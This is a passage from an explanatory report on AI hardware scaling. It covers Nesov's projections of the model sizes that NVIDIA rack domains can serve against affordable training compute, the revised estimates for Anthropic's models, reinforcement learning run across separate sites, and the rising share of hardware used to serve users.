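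If a model is too large for one domain, each token has to pass through several domains in turn. Nesov assumes that half of the memory holds parameters and that users want 80 tokens per second. If the software produces about three tokens per pass, each pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. A GB200 reads its whole memory in 24 milliseconds. Passing through *N* domains takes (*N* + 1)/2 times as long, because the chips read all the parameters but only the active part of the cache. Two domains therefore take 36 milliseconds and three take 48, so the model has to fit in two.

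At four bits per parameter, two GB200 racks hold a model of about 27 trillion parameters. The newer GB300 has more memory but takes 36 milliseconds to read it, which leaves time for only one rack, so its limit is lower, at 20 trillion. Rubin reads its memory in 13 milliseconds and can use four racks.

Nesov's projections compare this limit with the model that developers could afford to train:

| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Model that compute would suit (trillion parameters) | Largest model that domains can serve (trillion parameters) |
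|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 | 20 to 27 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 30 | 83 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 240 | 442 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 650 | 1,700 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1,400 | 2,900 |

In 2024, developers had enough compute for models about three times larger than eight-GPU servers could serve at that speed. They could still use the compute, but on smaller models than they would have preferred. The 72-GPU rack removed that limit. Nesov expects training compute to be the scarcer resource from 2028. The projected runs grow only about 2.8-fold a year on average from 2026 to 2031, and they stay below the estimated cliff for 72-GPU racks.

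The limits for 2028 and later depend on NVIDIA's Kyber rack. If developers still had to use 72-GPU Rubin racks, they could serve a model of at most 83 trillion parameters, about a third of the size projected for 2028. If Kyber arrives with two dies per package instead of four, its memory halves and the limit falls to about 220 trillion, just under the projection. A Kyber that arrives late or with less memory could make the 2028 model smaller or slower to answer without reducing the compute used to train it.

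Several of Nesov's assumptions are open to dispute. Nesov assumes that expert traffic has to stay inside a domain, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model with experts spread over several servers. Nesov doubts that this would keep the largest models fast enough. The ratio of total parameters to those used for each token is also uncertain. In the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI*, a reader asked why leading models would still use one parameter in eight when the open model Kimi K2 uses about one in 30. Nesov answered that a sparser model needs fewer operations per token, which suits developers with little compute, but that a developer with plenty of compute and a fixed limit on total parameters gets a better model by using more of them for each token.

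Nesov also guesses that there are 200 trillion unique tokens of training data, so the later models have to be trained on the same data several times and be larger than they would with unlimited text. Other readers pointed out that the rules for matching a model's size to its data come from training runs thousands of times smaller.

Anthropic's statement is the most direct challenge. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining alone, at least three times the ceiling that Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. In reply to backslashN, Nesov accepted that some Opus models were probably below that ceiling and cut the estimate of the hardware used to train them from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Nesov now also guesses that Anthropic trained them with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. H100s perform half as many operations per second at 16 bits,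 which lowers the FLOP estimate even if the cluster and training time stay the same.

Nesov also lowered the estimate for a frontier model in 2027 from 6 × 10²⁷ to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If later projections fell by the same factor of four, runs would pass 10²⁸ FLOP between 2028 and 2029 and reach only about 5 × 10²⁸ in 2031. Training would stay further from the cliff, and the models would be smaller and therefore easier to fit into a domain.

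### Reinforcement learning and inference

Developers increasingly improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the software adjusts the model's parameters to favour the attempts that score well. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported by 机器之心, shows how much this can achieve without a larger pretraining run. GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined index of capabilities, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than either but scored only 137.

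Reinforcement learning depends less than pretraining on a single large synchronous cluster. The model generates attempts at tasks the same way it answers users, so separate groups of racks can do this without waiting for one another. They have to receive new parameters from time to time and send back their results, which are mostly text. A model with ten trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 10 terabytes, which a single 800 Gb/s network port could deliver in 100 seconds. Racks at different sites could therefore share the work.

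The step that adjusts the parameters still needs fast links, because it runs the model forward and backward as in pretraining. Its share of the total compute depends on how long the attempts are and how many the software uses. Developers rarely publish these figures, so it is unclear how much of their reinforcement learning could run outside the main cluster. Kaplan adds that experiments and synthetic data also need a lot of compute. Experiments consist of many separate jobs, most of them much smaller than a flagship run.

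Serving users also takes up a growing share of hardware. Madhavan and colleagues report that Google processed more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, about seven times as many as a year before. That is over 100 trillion a day. Developers typically train a large open model on 30 to 45 trillion tokens over three or four months. Each token takes about three times as much arithmetic in training, so for models of equal size, Google's traffic would use as much arithmetic in about a day as such a training run does in total. This comparison overstates the arithmetic used to serve users if much of the traffic goes to small models. Even so, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, which leaves developers less hardware for single training runs.

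Operators can divide this work among many sites, because each request needs only the racks that hold one copy of the model. Inside those racks, however, fast links matter more as chips improve. In Madhavan and colleagues' simulation of prompt reading, optical domains bring larger gains on the next generation of GPUs than on current ones:

| Prompt length | Largest speed-up, current GPUs | Largest speed-up, next generation |
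|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 million tokens | 2.3 times | 4.5 times |

On current GPUs, the gains for the two longer prompts come mostly from spreading the work over several racks, so bandwidth between racks is most useful to operators who need quick answers to very long prompts.
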